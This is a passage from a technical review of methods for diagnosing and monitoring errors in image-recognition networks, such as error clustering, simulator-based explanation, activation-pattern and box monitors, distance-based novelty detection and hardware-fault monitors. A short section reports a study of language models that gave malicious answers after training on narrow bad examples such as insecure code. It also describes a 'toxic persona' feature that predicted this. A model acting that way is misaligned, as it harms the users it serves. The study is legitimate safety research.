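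HUDD starts from the test images that the network got wrong, which for the gaze network were 5,371 out of 132,630. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation on each image and keeps the relevance scores of the units in every internal layer, whereas an ordinary heatmap shows only the pixels. Fahmy and colleagues prefer internal layers because they tend to filter out irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background. These internal heatmaps are large. Five of the six networks in the study follow AlexNet, an older image classifier whose eighth layer gives a table of 169 by 256 scores, or about 43,000 per image.

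The program then rescales the scores of each layer to lie between 0 and 1 and measures how far apart every two images are:

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢⱼ (Hₐ(i, j) − H_b(i, j))² )

Here Hₐ and H_b are the heatmaps of images a and b. If a layer had only three units, image A might have relevance scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, image B 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and image C 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The distance from A to B is 0.14, and from A to C it is 1.13. The network probably got A and B wrong for the same reason, since it relied on much the same units for both.

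To form the groups, the program treats each image as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which further splitting hardly makes them tighter. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. This stage took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, depending on the network.

An engineer then looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they share. In two of the gaze network's clusters, the pupil was barely visible, and in two others, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. The network had misclassified these eyes in different ways, including as "top centre" and "top left", so sorting the errors by predicted class would have separated them.

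The right fix for an error depends on its cause. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) distinguishes four causes: borderline cases, gaps in the training data (for instance, faces turned left with the eyes looking right), missing output classes and unrealistic simulator images. Retraining helps with borderline cases and gaps in the data. Developers have to add missing classes themselves, as when a classifier with eight gaze directions needs a ninth for eyes looking straight ahead.

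For retraining, the engineer collects a large set of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar failure. Every image has a nearest cluster, even if the network handles it perfectly, so HUDD limits how many images each cluster may take:

U = s · N · (1 − A) · c

N is the size of the test set, A is the network's accuracy on it, c is the cluster's share of all errors, and s is a fraction that reflects the labelling budget (0.3 in the study). For the gaze network, which has an accuracy of 95.95%, the product of the first three factors is about 1,610 images, so a cluster with a tenth of the errors receives 161. The formula assumes that the new images contain errors at the same rate and from the same causes as the test set. This is reasonable if both come from the same source, but less so if the new images are from a different car or country.

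Engineers label only the selected images. HUDD then duplicates images in the smaller clusters until all clusters are equally large, so that a rare cause gets as much weight as a common one. It adds these images to the original training data and continues training from the network's existing weights.

### What the clusters are worth

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on four IEE networks that use simulated images and two networks that use real photographs. They compared it with two simpler procedures that used the same number of newly labelled images, chosen at random. The table gives results for the better of these two procedures.

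| Task | Errors | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best random procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
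| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

HUDD's most prominent result is a gain of 30 percentage points on facial landmarks, but random selection gained nearly 29. Most of the improvement came from training on more varied data. The landmark network was originally trained on six computer-generated faces and tested on a seventh, and the new images added two more faces. HUDD's own contribution is its margin over random selection, which was small but positive on all six networks, ranging from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

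The saving in inspection work is much larger. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster inspects 80 of the gaze network's 5,371 errors and 355 of the 1,554 landmark errors.

This only helps if the images in a cluster share a cause. Fahmy and colleagues could check this for simulated images because they knew the settings behind each picture, such as head angle or light direction. They compared the variance of each setting within a cluster with its variance among all errors. If head angle has a variance of 400 among all errors and 40 within one cluster, for example, the reduction is 90%. All clusters for gaze and head pose had at least one setting with a reduction of 50% or more, as did 96% of the landmark clusters and 57% of those for closed eyes. The test is fairly lenient. With 54 settings to choose from and about 22 images per cluster, some of the landmark clusters could have passed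 by luck.

In a stricter test, the setting also had to be one the researchers had listed beforehand as a likely cause of errors, and the cluster's average had to lie near a risky value, such as the border between two gaze directions. About 87% of the gaze clusters and 88% of the head-pose clusters passed, but again only 57% of the closed-eye clusters did. The two head-pose clusters that failed shared visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Teeth were not on the researchers' list, so the clusters revealed something unexpected.

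### MODE and SAFE

MODE (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) also uses a network's internal states to choose retraining data, but it does not sort the errors by cause. Its central step, "state differential analysis", compares these states. According to Fahmy and colleagues, MODE trains additional layers to capture what the activations behind the errors have in common, and uses them to select new training images. An engineer therefore has to modify and retrain the network several times before the repair begins.

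On the eyeglasses task, MODE raised accuracy from 83% to 89%, and HUDD raised it from 84% to 97%. Fahmy and colleagues took MODE's figures from the original publication because no implementation was available, and the two networks had different architectures, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods. Random selection also reached almost 97% on the same task, so MODE's lower result may well come from the network or the training procedure.

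SAFE, described in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), is a more serious competitor, and it doesn't look inside the failing network. It runs each failing image through VGG16, a separate classifier trained on a large collection of general photographs, then reduces VGG16's output to 256 numbers per image and clusters those. The clustering method joins images that have enough close neighbours, so a cluster can be long or curved. This suits errors such as a borderline gaze seen from many head angles, where neighbouring images look alike but the two ends of the series do not.

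SAFE matched or beat HUDD on nearly every measure. For closed eyes, all of its clusters passed the stricter test, against 57% for HUDD, and the two were about level for gaze and head pose. Attaoui and colleagues also counted how many of the risky values on their list had at least one matching cluster. SAFE covered 92% of them for gaze, 64% for closed eyes and 80% for head pose, against 71%, 50% and 60% for HUDD. HUDD's coverage contradicts the earlier claim that it had found all the distinct causes of error. Retraining with SAFE gave higher accuracy on all six networks, by 0.1 to 3.9 points, although SAFE selected about 30% more images for landmarks, where the margin was largest. For the gaze network's new images, SAFE needed 3 minutes and 74 megabytes, while HUDD needed 65 minutes and 79 gigabytes.

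This result is awkward for introspection because VGG16's features, which were computed without using the failing network, gave better groups than that network's own relevance scores. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may miss visible details such as the shape of the eye, and that when most relevance scores are close to zero, thousands of tiny differences add noise to the distance. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, Fahmy (2023) later planted known failures in networks to compare many combinations of features and clustering methods. The combination he singles out for rare failures also uses VGG16.

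But each of these images showed a single eye, face or traffic sign, cropped from its surroundings. In a full street scene, general-purpose features would also capture the buildings, trees and weather, so two pictures of the same street might be grouped together even if the detector failed on them for different reasons. Internal readings could work better on such scenes. Attaoui and colleagues leave uncropped images to future work.

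### Whether the engineer names the right cause

An engineer can misread a cluster, because it is only a set of images. Attaoui and colleagues tested this with 19 doctoral students, who looked at images from a cluster and picked the common feature from a list. 89% chose correctly with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences are small enough to be chance, but looking at more images didn't help much. The students also had an easier task than an engineer, who has to think of the cause without a list.

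HUDD's accuracy gains also don't show that the engineer named the clusters correctly. The program selects images for retraining by their distance to the clusters and doesn't use the names, so the retrained network would be just as accurate if every name were wrong.

SEDE addresses this problem by replacing the engineer's description with a condition that can be tested. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, start with HUDD's clusters of real photographs and use a simulator to recreate each cluster. An evolutionary search varies and recombines the simulator's settings over many rounds, keeping the most promising results. It runs three times:

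- The first search looks for varied images whose heatmaps place them inside the cluster. Variety matters because the search might otherwise produce only blue-eyed people, and eye colour would look like part of the cause.
- The second looks for images close to these on which the network fails.
- The third looks for images close to the failures on which the network succeeds.

A rule-learning program then compares the failures with the successes. The resulting rule might be that the network fails when the head points up by more than 10° and sideways by more than 50°. An engineer who saw only the photographs might notice that the faces are turned but miss that the failures also depend on the light.

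Fahmy and colleagues tested each condition by generating 500 new images that met it. Two head-pose networks, trained with different simulators, got 87% and 85% of random simulated images right. On images that met the conditions, their accuracy fell to between 6% and 80% for one network and between 34% and 67% for the other. The landmark network's accuracy fell from 43% to between 2% and 39%. The drop was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 conditions. This is much better evidence for a cause than noticing a feature that five images share, because the condition predicts failures on images that weren't used to find it.

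The method can only describe features that the simulator can render. Fahmy and colleagues had to drop 5 of the original 31 clusters, one of them probably because its cause was jewellery, which the simulator doesn't include. The searches are also slow, taking 80 hours on average with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more realistic one.

Retraining on images that met the conditions improved accuracy on real photographs from 80% to 86% for the landmark network, and from 52% to 56% and from 51% to 70% for the two head-pose networks. When HUDD selected from random simulated images instead, accuracy improved on only one of the three networks and fell on the other two. So HUDD's selection can lower accuracy when the available images contain few of the failures it targets. The real test photographs for head pose all showed the same person, so the head-pose gains may not carry over to other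 drivers.

### Rules over neuron values

SEDE's conditions are defined by simulator settings, which a car's camera does not provide during driving. A runtime check has to detect the same situation from data that is available then, such as the network's activations.

Feature-guided analysis produces rules of this kind. The engineer chooses a feature that people can name, labels each image according to whether it has the feature, and records the activations of one layer. A program then builds a decision tree, which sorts the images by comparing one unit's activation at a time with a threshold. Each path through the tree that ends in a group with only one label becomes a rule. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, give this illustration:

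If unit 31 ≤ 4.32 and unit 45 ≤ 1.94, the feature is present.

A rule's precision is the share of images meeting the rule that have the feature, and its recall is the share of images with the feature that meet the rule. In one example, 4,000 test images have the feature. The first rule holds for 2,900 of them and for 31 images without the feature, which gives a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 72.5%. A second rule from the same tree holds for the remaining 1,100 and for 221 images without the feature, so its precision is 83.3% and its recall is 27.5%.

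Earlier work used only the best single rule for each feature, which tends to be precise but to miss many cases. Formica and colleagues combine several rules and treat the feature as present if any one of them holds. Each image follows exactly one path through the tree, so no image can meet two rules, and the recalls add up. In the example, the two rules together reach 100% recall, but precision falls to 94.1% because the combined rule includes all 252 false matches.

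They tested the method on one network that reads handwritten digits and two that classify tissue samples from lymphomas, combining the ten rules with the highest recall on the training data:

| Network | Precision, one rule | Precision, ten rules | Recall, one rule | Recall, ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.7% | 98.8% | 59.6% | 85.3% |
| Lymphoma, first network | 99.6% | 98.9% | 53.9% | 84.7% |
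| Lymphoma, second network | 99.6% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 98.7% |

The gain in recall reduces precision very little, but the rules become hard to read. On the digit network, raising recall on the training data to 95% lengthened the average rule from 20 conditions to 780. A computer can still evaluate a rule that long quickly, but an engineer can no longer use it to understand the network.

These tests were also easier than a safety application would be. The features were the networks' own output classes or groups of them, such as "line" for the digits 1, 4 and 7. A layer near the output of a good digit classifier will separate the digits, so a rule can do well by reproducing the network's output. For the lymphomas, Formica and colleagues kept only image patches that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%, which removed the difficult ones. Earlier results on more realistic networks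 were weaker. Single rules averaged 77% precision and 62% recall on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, and 74% and 32% on the object detector YOLOv4-Tiny.

### Concepts and rules about the world

Some useful checks can be based on common knowledge, without any record of past failures. For example, eyes usually belong to a living creature, so if a detector's layers respond to an eye but its output contains no obstacle, it has probably made a mistake. "Eye" is not one of the detector's output classes, so *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) finds the concept in the activations instead.

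Schwalbe starts from an existing method called Net2Vec. An engineer marks the eyes in a small number of images and trains a linear model to predict, from a layer's activations, where the eyes are. This is in effect a linear probe applied at every position, and it leaves the detector unchanged. The probe's weights form a vector, called the concept embedding, that represents "eye" in that layer. Schwalbe adapted the method to large object detectors, high-resolution images and small parts such as eyes.

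With the concept in hand, an engineer can write the rule "eyes usually belong to an obstacle" in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. If e is the degree to which the probe finds an eye at some position and o the degree to which the detector reports an obstacle there, a common definition gives the rule this truth value:

t = min(1, 1 − e + o)

If the probe gives 0.9 for an eye and the detector gives 0.95 for an obstacle, t is 1. If the detector gives only 0.1, t drops to 0.2, and the monitor can raise an alarm. This check could catch some of the detector's silent failures. Schwalbe reports that monitoring rules this way uncovered a substantial number of errors at runtime.

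The network may encode the concept badly. If the probe finds no eye, e is near zero and t is 1 whatever the detector does, so the rule doesn't help. The same happens when a pedestrian faces away. The check can only catch errors that arise after the layer it reads. The most worrying case is when darkness or blur wipes out the eye in the early layers, and the detector and the probe both miss the person.

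Schwalbe proposes testing the encoding before relying on it. An engineer can measure whether a layer represents the concepts that matter for the task, whether its representation of a person stays the same when irrelevant properties such as body size change, and whether related concepts have similar embeddings. If a layer fails these tests, it is a poor place for a monitor, and the engineer has also learned something about the network. Passing them shows only that the layer encodes the concepts on the test images. As with probes in general, the network may not use the information that the probe can read. That matters less than usual for this check, because the rule is useful precisely when the network has encoded the eye but doesn't use it.

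### A case from language models

Internal readings can help diagnose an error and then check for it in language models too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. They used sparse autoencoders to compare activations before and after this training and found several features connected with ill-intentioned characters. The one that most strongly influenced the behaviour, a "toxic persona" feature, also predicted whether a given model would misbehave, so a developer could check it after each round of training.

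Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. A developer could have tried this repair without knowing about the feature or looking inside the model. The internal readings were useful for explaining the fault and detecting it.

### From a cluster to a runtime test

The methods for images can be combined into one procedure, although none of the studies above carries out all of it. Suppose HUDD finds a cluster of gaze errors, and an engineer looks at five of the images and writes down "head turned away". She then runs SEDE, which returns a more exact condition, here an example from Fahmy and colleagues: the driver's head is turned by more than 60° and the light comes from an angle above 45°, so that a shadow covers both eyes.

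The simulator can now produce as many labelled images as she likes, say 2,000 that meet the condition and 2,000 that don't. She records the activations of a late layer for all of them and builds a decision tree from these. It might yield the rule that the condition holds if unit 12 is above 3.1 and unit 40 is at most 0.6. In the car, a program checks both comparisons for every frame. When both are true, it flags the gaze reading as unreliable, and the distracted-driver warning system stops using the reading until the flag clears.

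She has to test the rule on real images before any of this goes into a car, because the tree was built only from simulated ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 labelled frames from test drives, 300 meet the condition. The network is wrong on 270 of these and on 388 of the other 9,700.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze reading wrong | 232 | 426 | 658 |
| Gaze reading right | 68 | 9,274 | 9,342 |
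| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

With these invented figures, the false-alarm rate is only 0.7%, and more than three in four alarms point to a real error. But the missed-error rate is 65%, because most of the errors have other causes. A narrow check can be very reliable for one problem and still be a poor monitor for the whole network. The engineer should also examine the 270 errors within the condition separately. The network may produce unusual activations exactly when it misreads the shadow, and the rule would then miss those errors and work only on frames the network already handles correctly.

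She can repeat the procedure for each cluster, but every check she adds will address a failure that somebody has already seen. Fahmy and colleagues argue that clustering still reveals rare failures that average accuracy hides. Their eye simulator, for instance, seldom produced heads turned as far as possible to one side, so a network could fail on all of them and still score well. But a failure that never occurs in the test set can't form a cluster. A rule about eyes and obstacles can catch a failure that nobody has observed, provided that somebody thought of the rule. For situations that nobody foresaw, a monitor needs another standard of comparison, and the most readily available one is a record of the network's activations on its training data.

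## Monitors that compare activations with those seen in training

This kind of monitor needs no examples of failure. After training, an engineer runs the training data through the network again and stores a compact description of the activations in one layer. While the network is in use, the monitor compares each new input's activations with this description and raises an alarm if they fall outside it. If the description is too exact, almost every new input raises an alarm, and if it is too loose, none does.

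### On-off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records one bit for each unit in a layer near the output, 1 if the unit's activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. Units in such a layer tend to respond to high-level features, so the pattern of bits is roughly a record of which features the network found. For each class, the engineer stores the patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly. At runtime, the monitor compares the new pattern only with those stored for the predicted class. If the network classifies a scooter as a car, and the pattern matches none of those stored for cars, the monitor raises an alarm.

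Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because a layer of 40 units can form more than a trillion patterns, and even 60,000 training images cover almost none of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the stored patterns for one class are 101 and 100. A new input gives 011, which differs from 101 in the first two positions and from 100 in all three, so its distance to the nearest stored pattern is 2. The monitor raises an alarm at a tolerance of 1 but not at 2. A tolerance of 2 is useless in a layer this small, because all eight possible patterns are within two changes of 101 or 100, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

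The program stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, which tests one unit after another and merges branches that lead to the same answer. For 101 and 100, it tests whether the first unit is on and the second off, and skips the third. Checking a pattern takes at most one test per unit, however many images went into the diagram. To raise the tolerance by one, the program drops the test for each unit in turn and combines the results. Dropping the test for the first unit from 101, for instance, also admits 001. In practice, the diagrams can handle about 200 units. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues keep only the units that most influence the class score. In the last layer before the output, that influence is the weight connecting the unit to the class.

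They tested a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of its validation images wrong. Per 10,000 images, with 119 errors, their percentages work out as follows:

| Tolerance | Alarms | Real errors among them | Missed-error rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 31% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 84% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues stress that at a tolerance of 2 the monitor rarely raises an alarm, and that almost a third of its alarms point to a real error. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors. For a second network, which classifies traffic signs, they built a monitor for the stop sign only. It raised an alarm on a third of the images at a tolerance of 0 and on 4.6% at a tolerance of 3, where 55% of the alarms pointed to real errors. The 55% figure is imprecise, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images,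 in which six of 11 alarms would point to errors.

A network can produce an unfamiliar activation pattern even when its output looks confident. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) attached a pattern monitor to a network for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal images. A few images produced patterns that had not occurred in training, yet the network classified them with at least 92% confidence. They don't report whether those classifications were wrong. The developers also found that they could use the patterns to show doctors the training images whose patterns were closest to the patient's.

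### Boxes

An on-off pattern treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 50. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that instead records, for each class, the lowest and highest activation of each unit over the correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per unit. In the paper's small example, the first unit's activations range from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39 over five training inputs of one class. If the network predicts that class for a new input with activations of 0.02 and 0.45, the monitor raises an alarm because the second value is out of range.

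Boxes take much less time and memory than patterns. On the digit network, Henzinger and colleagues needed 8 seconds to build boxes for four layers and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. The pattern method took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check for just one layer, and with a layer of 84 units it ran out of memory on an 8-gigabyte laptop.

A box checks each unit separately, so it can accept a combination of activations unlike any seen in training. In a hypothetical layer, one unit responds to the outline of legs and another to reflective strips. Pedestrians by day give activations of 4 to 5 on the first unit and 0 to 1 on the second, and pedestrians at night give the reverse. A single box around all of them runs from 0 to 5 on both units. It accepts an input with 0 on both, which has neither legs nor strips and resembles no pedestrian in the training data. Two smaller boxes, one for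 day and one for night, would reject it.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore group each class's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. *BAM* (2024) applies the idea to an object detector, covering the features of known objects with many small boxes and leaving the detector unchanged. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) puts boxes around activations in the small extra layers that developers add to fine-tune a language model, to filter out questions beyond the model's competence. Smaller boxes admit fewer strange combinations but also reject more ordinary inputs. In the extreme case, each box holds one training image and the monitor rejects every new image. A monitor that checks the features of each detected object also cannot flag a pedestrian that the detector overlooks.

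A few unusual training images can also make a box much larger. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) studied an image classifier that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and found that many of these lay far from the rest of their class. Across their experiments, building the boxes without misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.

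Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never rejects an input that went into its boxes, and that once no further example of the known classes could enlarge the boxes, every input that triggers an alarm lies outside the predicted class. Nobody can confirm that condition for street scenes. In the experiments, the researchers simulated it by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which rules out false alarms on those images. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were so incomplete that they had to be enlarged by 10%.

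### Guarantees against false alarms

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tried such monitors on a laboratory race track and found that false alarms were a practical problem. Tiny changes in the light during the day pushed activations out of the stored set, although nothing unusual had happened.

Cheng's remedy is to store, for each training image, all the activations that slight changes to the image could produce. For example, the edge-detecting unit with weights of −1 and 2 and a constant of −0.5 has an activation of 1.1 for pixels of 0.2 and 0.9. If each pixel may be off by up to 0.05, the activation can be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.25, and the box has to contain that whole range. For deeper layers, the program carries the ranges forward from layer to layer. These ranges are wider than necessary because this simple calculation treats units that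 depend on the same pixels as if they varied independently. An on-off monitor accepts both bits for a unit whose range includes both zero and positive values.

The guarantee that follows is exact. Let Gⱼ(x) be the j-th value of input x at the place where the engineer allows the change (the pixels or some early layer), and let Δ be the largest change allowed. The monitor stays silent for x whenever some training input t satisfies

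|Gⱼ(x) − Gⱼ(t)| ≤ Δ for every j

Every alarm therefore comes from an input that differs from each training input by more than Δ in at least one value. However, an input that raises no alarm may still be far from all the training data. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the network's output is right. Its measure of similarity is narrow, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along every edge by much more than 0.05.

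On the race track, the construction reduced false alarms from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. At ten images per second, that would still be one false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. A low false-alarm rate alone does not show that a monitor works well, since some other monitors raised no false alarms but hardly ever raised any alarm.

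Boxes can also be part of a mathematical proof. Proving that a large network never gives a dangerous output is infeasible if the proof has to start from every possible image. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a method in which the engineer proves only that no combination of activations inside the box can lead the remaining layers to such an output. At runtime, the monitor checks that the activations are inside the box, and an alarm means that the proof does not apply to this input. The strange combinations in the box don't invalidate the proof, because it has to cover them too, but they may make a proof impossible to find. The proof can rule out an output such as "steer hard left", but it can't show that the output is right for the scene.

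### Distances

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how units vary together. For each class c, the engineer computes the mean μ_c of the activations, usually in the last layer before the class scores. A single matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how strongly each pair of units varies together around those means. For a new input with activations h, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

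D(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that is 2 above the mean on both units has a score of 4.2, while one that is 2 above on one unit and 2 below on the other has a score of 80, although each value is ordinary on its own. A monitor that only checked whether each unit was within 3 of its mean would accept both inputs.

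The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that this is far from true for many modern networks. Müller and Hein set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar images. It also accepted 31.3% of unfamiliar images for a network with 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and 58.2% for a more accurate network (87.1%). Papers on this subject usually call the share of unfamiliar images accepted the false positive rate, because they count "familiar" as the positive answer.

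The cause was the overall size of the activations, which varied far more in the second network than the formula assumes. Inputs with small activations got low scores whether they were familiar or not, which is why plain black or single-colour pictures often pass as familiar. Müller and Hein first divide each activation vector by its length, so that only its direction affects the score. This improved the results consistently across 44 ImageNet models. The best combination of network and monitor still missed 18.4% of the novel images in the harder of their collections, while rejecting 5% of familiar images.

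The other common choice makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It stores the activation vector of every training input, scaled to length 1, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest:

S(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = h/‖h‖

A million stored vectors of 1,024 numbers take up about 4 gigabytes, while the means and the matrix for 1,000 classes need about 8 megabytes. *ReMaD* (2026) rules out nearest neighbours for its purposes because comparing each input with individual training samples can take a lot of computation.

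Nearest-neighbour searches led the benchmarks in 2022, but Müller and Hein's corrected Mahalanobis distance outperformed such searches in 2025. Work from 2026 mostly refines the same two ideas. *MahaVar* (2026) also measures how much an input's distances vary from class to class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favours Mahalanobis distances at several scales, and reports that detection gets worse when training pulls each class into a tight cluster. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict of a box with a distance, also monitors convolutional layers, and reports strong results on several benchmarks. Because scores vary so much between networks, engineers should test several of these methods on their own network before choosing one.

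### Activation ranges and hardware faults

Unusual activations are much better evidence of trouble when the hardware is at fault. A computer typically stores a weight of 0.5 as 32 bits. If a memory fault flips the highest bit of the exponent, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the activations that depend on it go far outside their normal range. If the fault flips the lowest bit of the fraction, the weight changes by less than a ten-millionth, and the output almost certainly stays the same. So harmful faults tend to be easy to detect. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses out-of-range activations to detect faults, then tries to restore plausible values so that the network can keep running.

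Fixed ranges miss subtler disturbances such as camera noise, which shifts many activations slightly. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for both these disturbances and memory faults. It sums each channel's activation map, then records the minimum, the maximum and the nine deciles of those sums. It compares each of these eleven markers with the range seen in a fifth of the training data. A memory fault usually moves the maximum a long way, while noise, blur or low contrast moves the middle markers slightly. A decision tree trained on examples of both kinds of fault then classifies the result.

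Two to four markers from two or three layers were enough for the monitor to catch 96% to 99.5% of the harmful faults in eight combinations of network and dataset, and 92% to 97% of its alarms were correct. The monitor added at most 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors, but 54% to that of AlexNet, a small classifier.

The test conditions favoured the monitor. A random bit flip changes the output only about 1% to 3% of the time, so Geissler and colleagues injected many extra faults into the three highest exponent bits. Their data contained about two faulty runs for every clean one. In a car, memory faults are very rare, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Geissler and colleagues also defined a harmful fault by its effect on the network's answer, which for the classifiers meant any change in the predicted class. Under this definition,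 a mistake by a fault-free network, such as taking a cyclist for a signpost, is not a fault for the monitor to detect.

### Whether unfamiliar means wrong

Most other monitors in this family rest on the belief that a network works well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues argue that this belief is a poor foundation for safety, and that researchers should test monitors on whether they catch wrong outputs. Their brightness example gives an idea of the problem. A classifier of small photographs was right on 93.7% of the original test images, and on 80.4% after they doubled the brightness factor. Suppose that a system receives 10,000 images of each kind, and that a perfect novelty detector flags every brightened image and no others:

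| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 1,960 | 630 | 2,590 |
| Network right | 8,040 | 9,370 | 17,410 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

This detector makes no mistakes about novelty. As an error monitor, it has a missed-error rate of 24% and a false-alarm rate of 46%.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of a new class, every alarm from a perfect novelty detector was correct, because the classifier had no correct label to choose. But in most of these cases the detector still missed the errors on familiar images, which made up more than 7% of all errors. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks. Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the test measured error detection or novelty detection.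 The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the novelty test. A manufacturer that chose a monitor by its score on a novelty benchmark could easily pick one that catches fewer errors.

It isn't clear what counts as unfamiliar. For example, there is no definite brightness at which an image stops being normal. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, because images have so many dimensions, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be familiar, and the network makes mistakes on some of those too.

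Later work has largely accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that use cameras to land, calls novelty at best a rough proxy for error. It adds that many detectors designed to detect novelty can also catch errors, if they are tested for that.

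Novelty alarms can be useful even when they don't predict errors. A safety case covers a system only in a stated environment. A pedestrian detector trained and tested in summer may recognise people in winter coats well, but nobody has measured whether it does. Ferreira and colleagues use this example, and that of an overturned truck, to illustrate a shift in which objects belong to known classes but look different. They want engineers to test monitors against each kind of unfamiliar input that a safety analysis identifies. An alarm on such an input warns the operator that the evidence for safety no longer applies, which is worth knowing even if every output so far has been right.

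Guérin and colleagues' own results somewhat support this reply. As they raised the brightness factor from 1 to 4, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Novelty predicted the accuracy of a whole batch fairly well, though it was a poor guide to whether the model would get any single image right. They accept that one could monitor such a decline over time, but treat this as a separate problem.

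It may therefore be better to watch the rate of alarms than to react to each one. At a tolerance of 2, the digit monitor should raise about 6 alarms per 1,000 images under normal conditions. If it raises 40, the conditions have almost certainly changed, although the rate doesn't identify which of the 1,000 answers are wrong. In their 2018 work on patterns, Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers treat frequent unseen patterns as a sign that the network needs an update. A car could respond sooner, for example by driving more slowly until the rate falls. But measuring the rate takes time, so it offers little protection to the first pedestrian the car meets after conditions change.

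The monitor uses the training data as a stand-in for the intended conditions, but that data may lack situations that the manufacturer meant to cover. The monitor will then raise alarms where the system is supposed to work, as it did on the race track. It can also miss changes in conditions that barely affect the layer it reads. For example, a network that never learned to tell ice from wet asphalt may produce the same activations for both. The car should use a thermometer, rain sensor or map as well where one can check a condition directly.

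Even a perfect novelty detector would miss errors made under familiar conditions, which accounted for 630 of the 2,590 errors in the brightness example. To catch these, an engineer can collect the network's mistakes, label them, and train a monitor to recognise the activations that accompany them.

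## Monitors that learn to predict a perception network's errors

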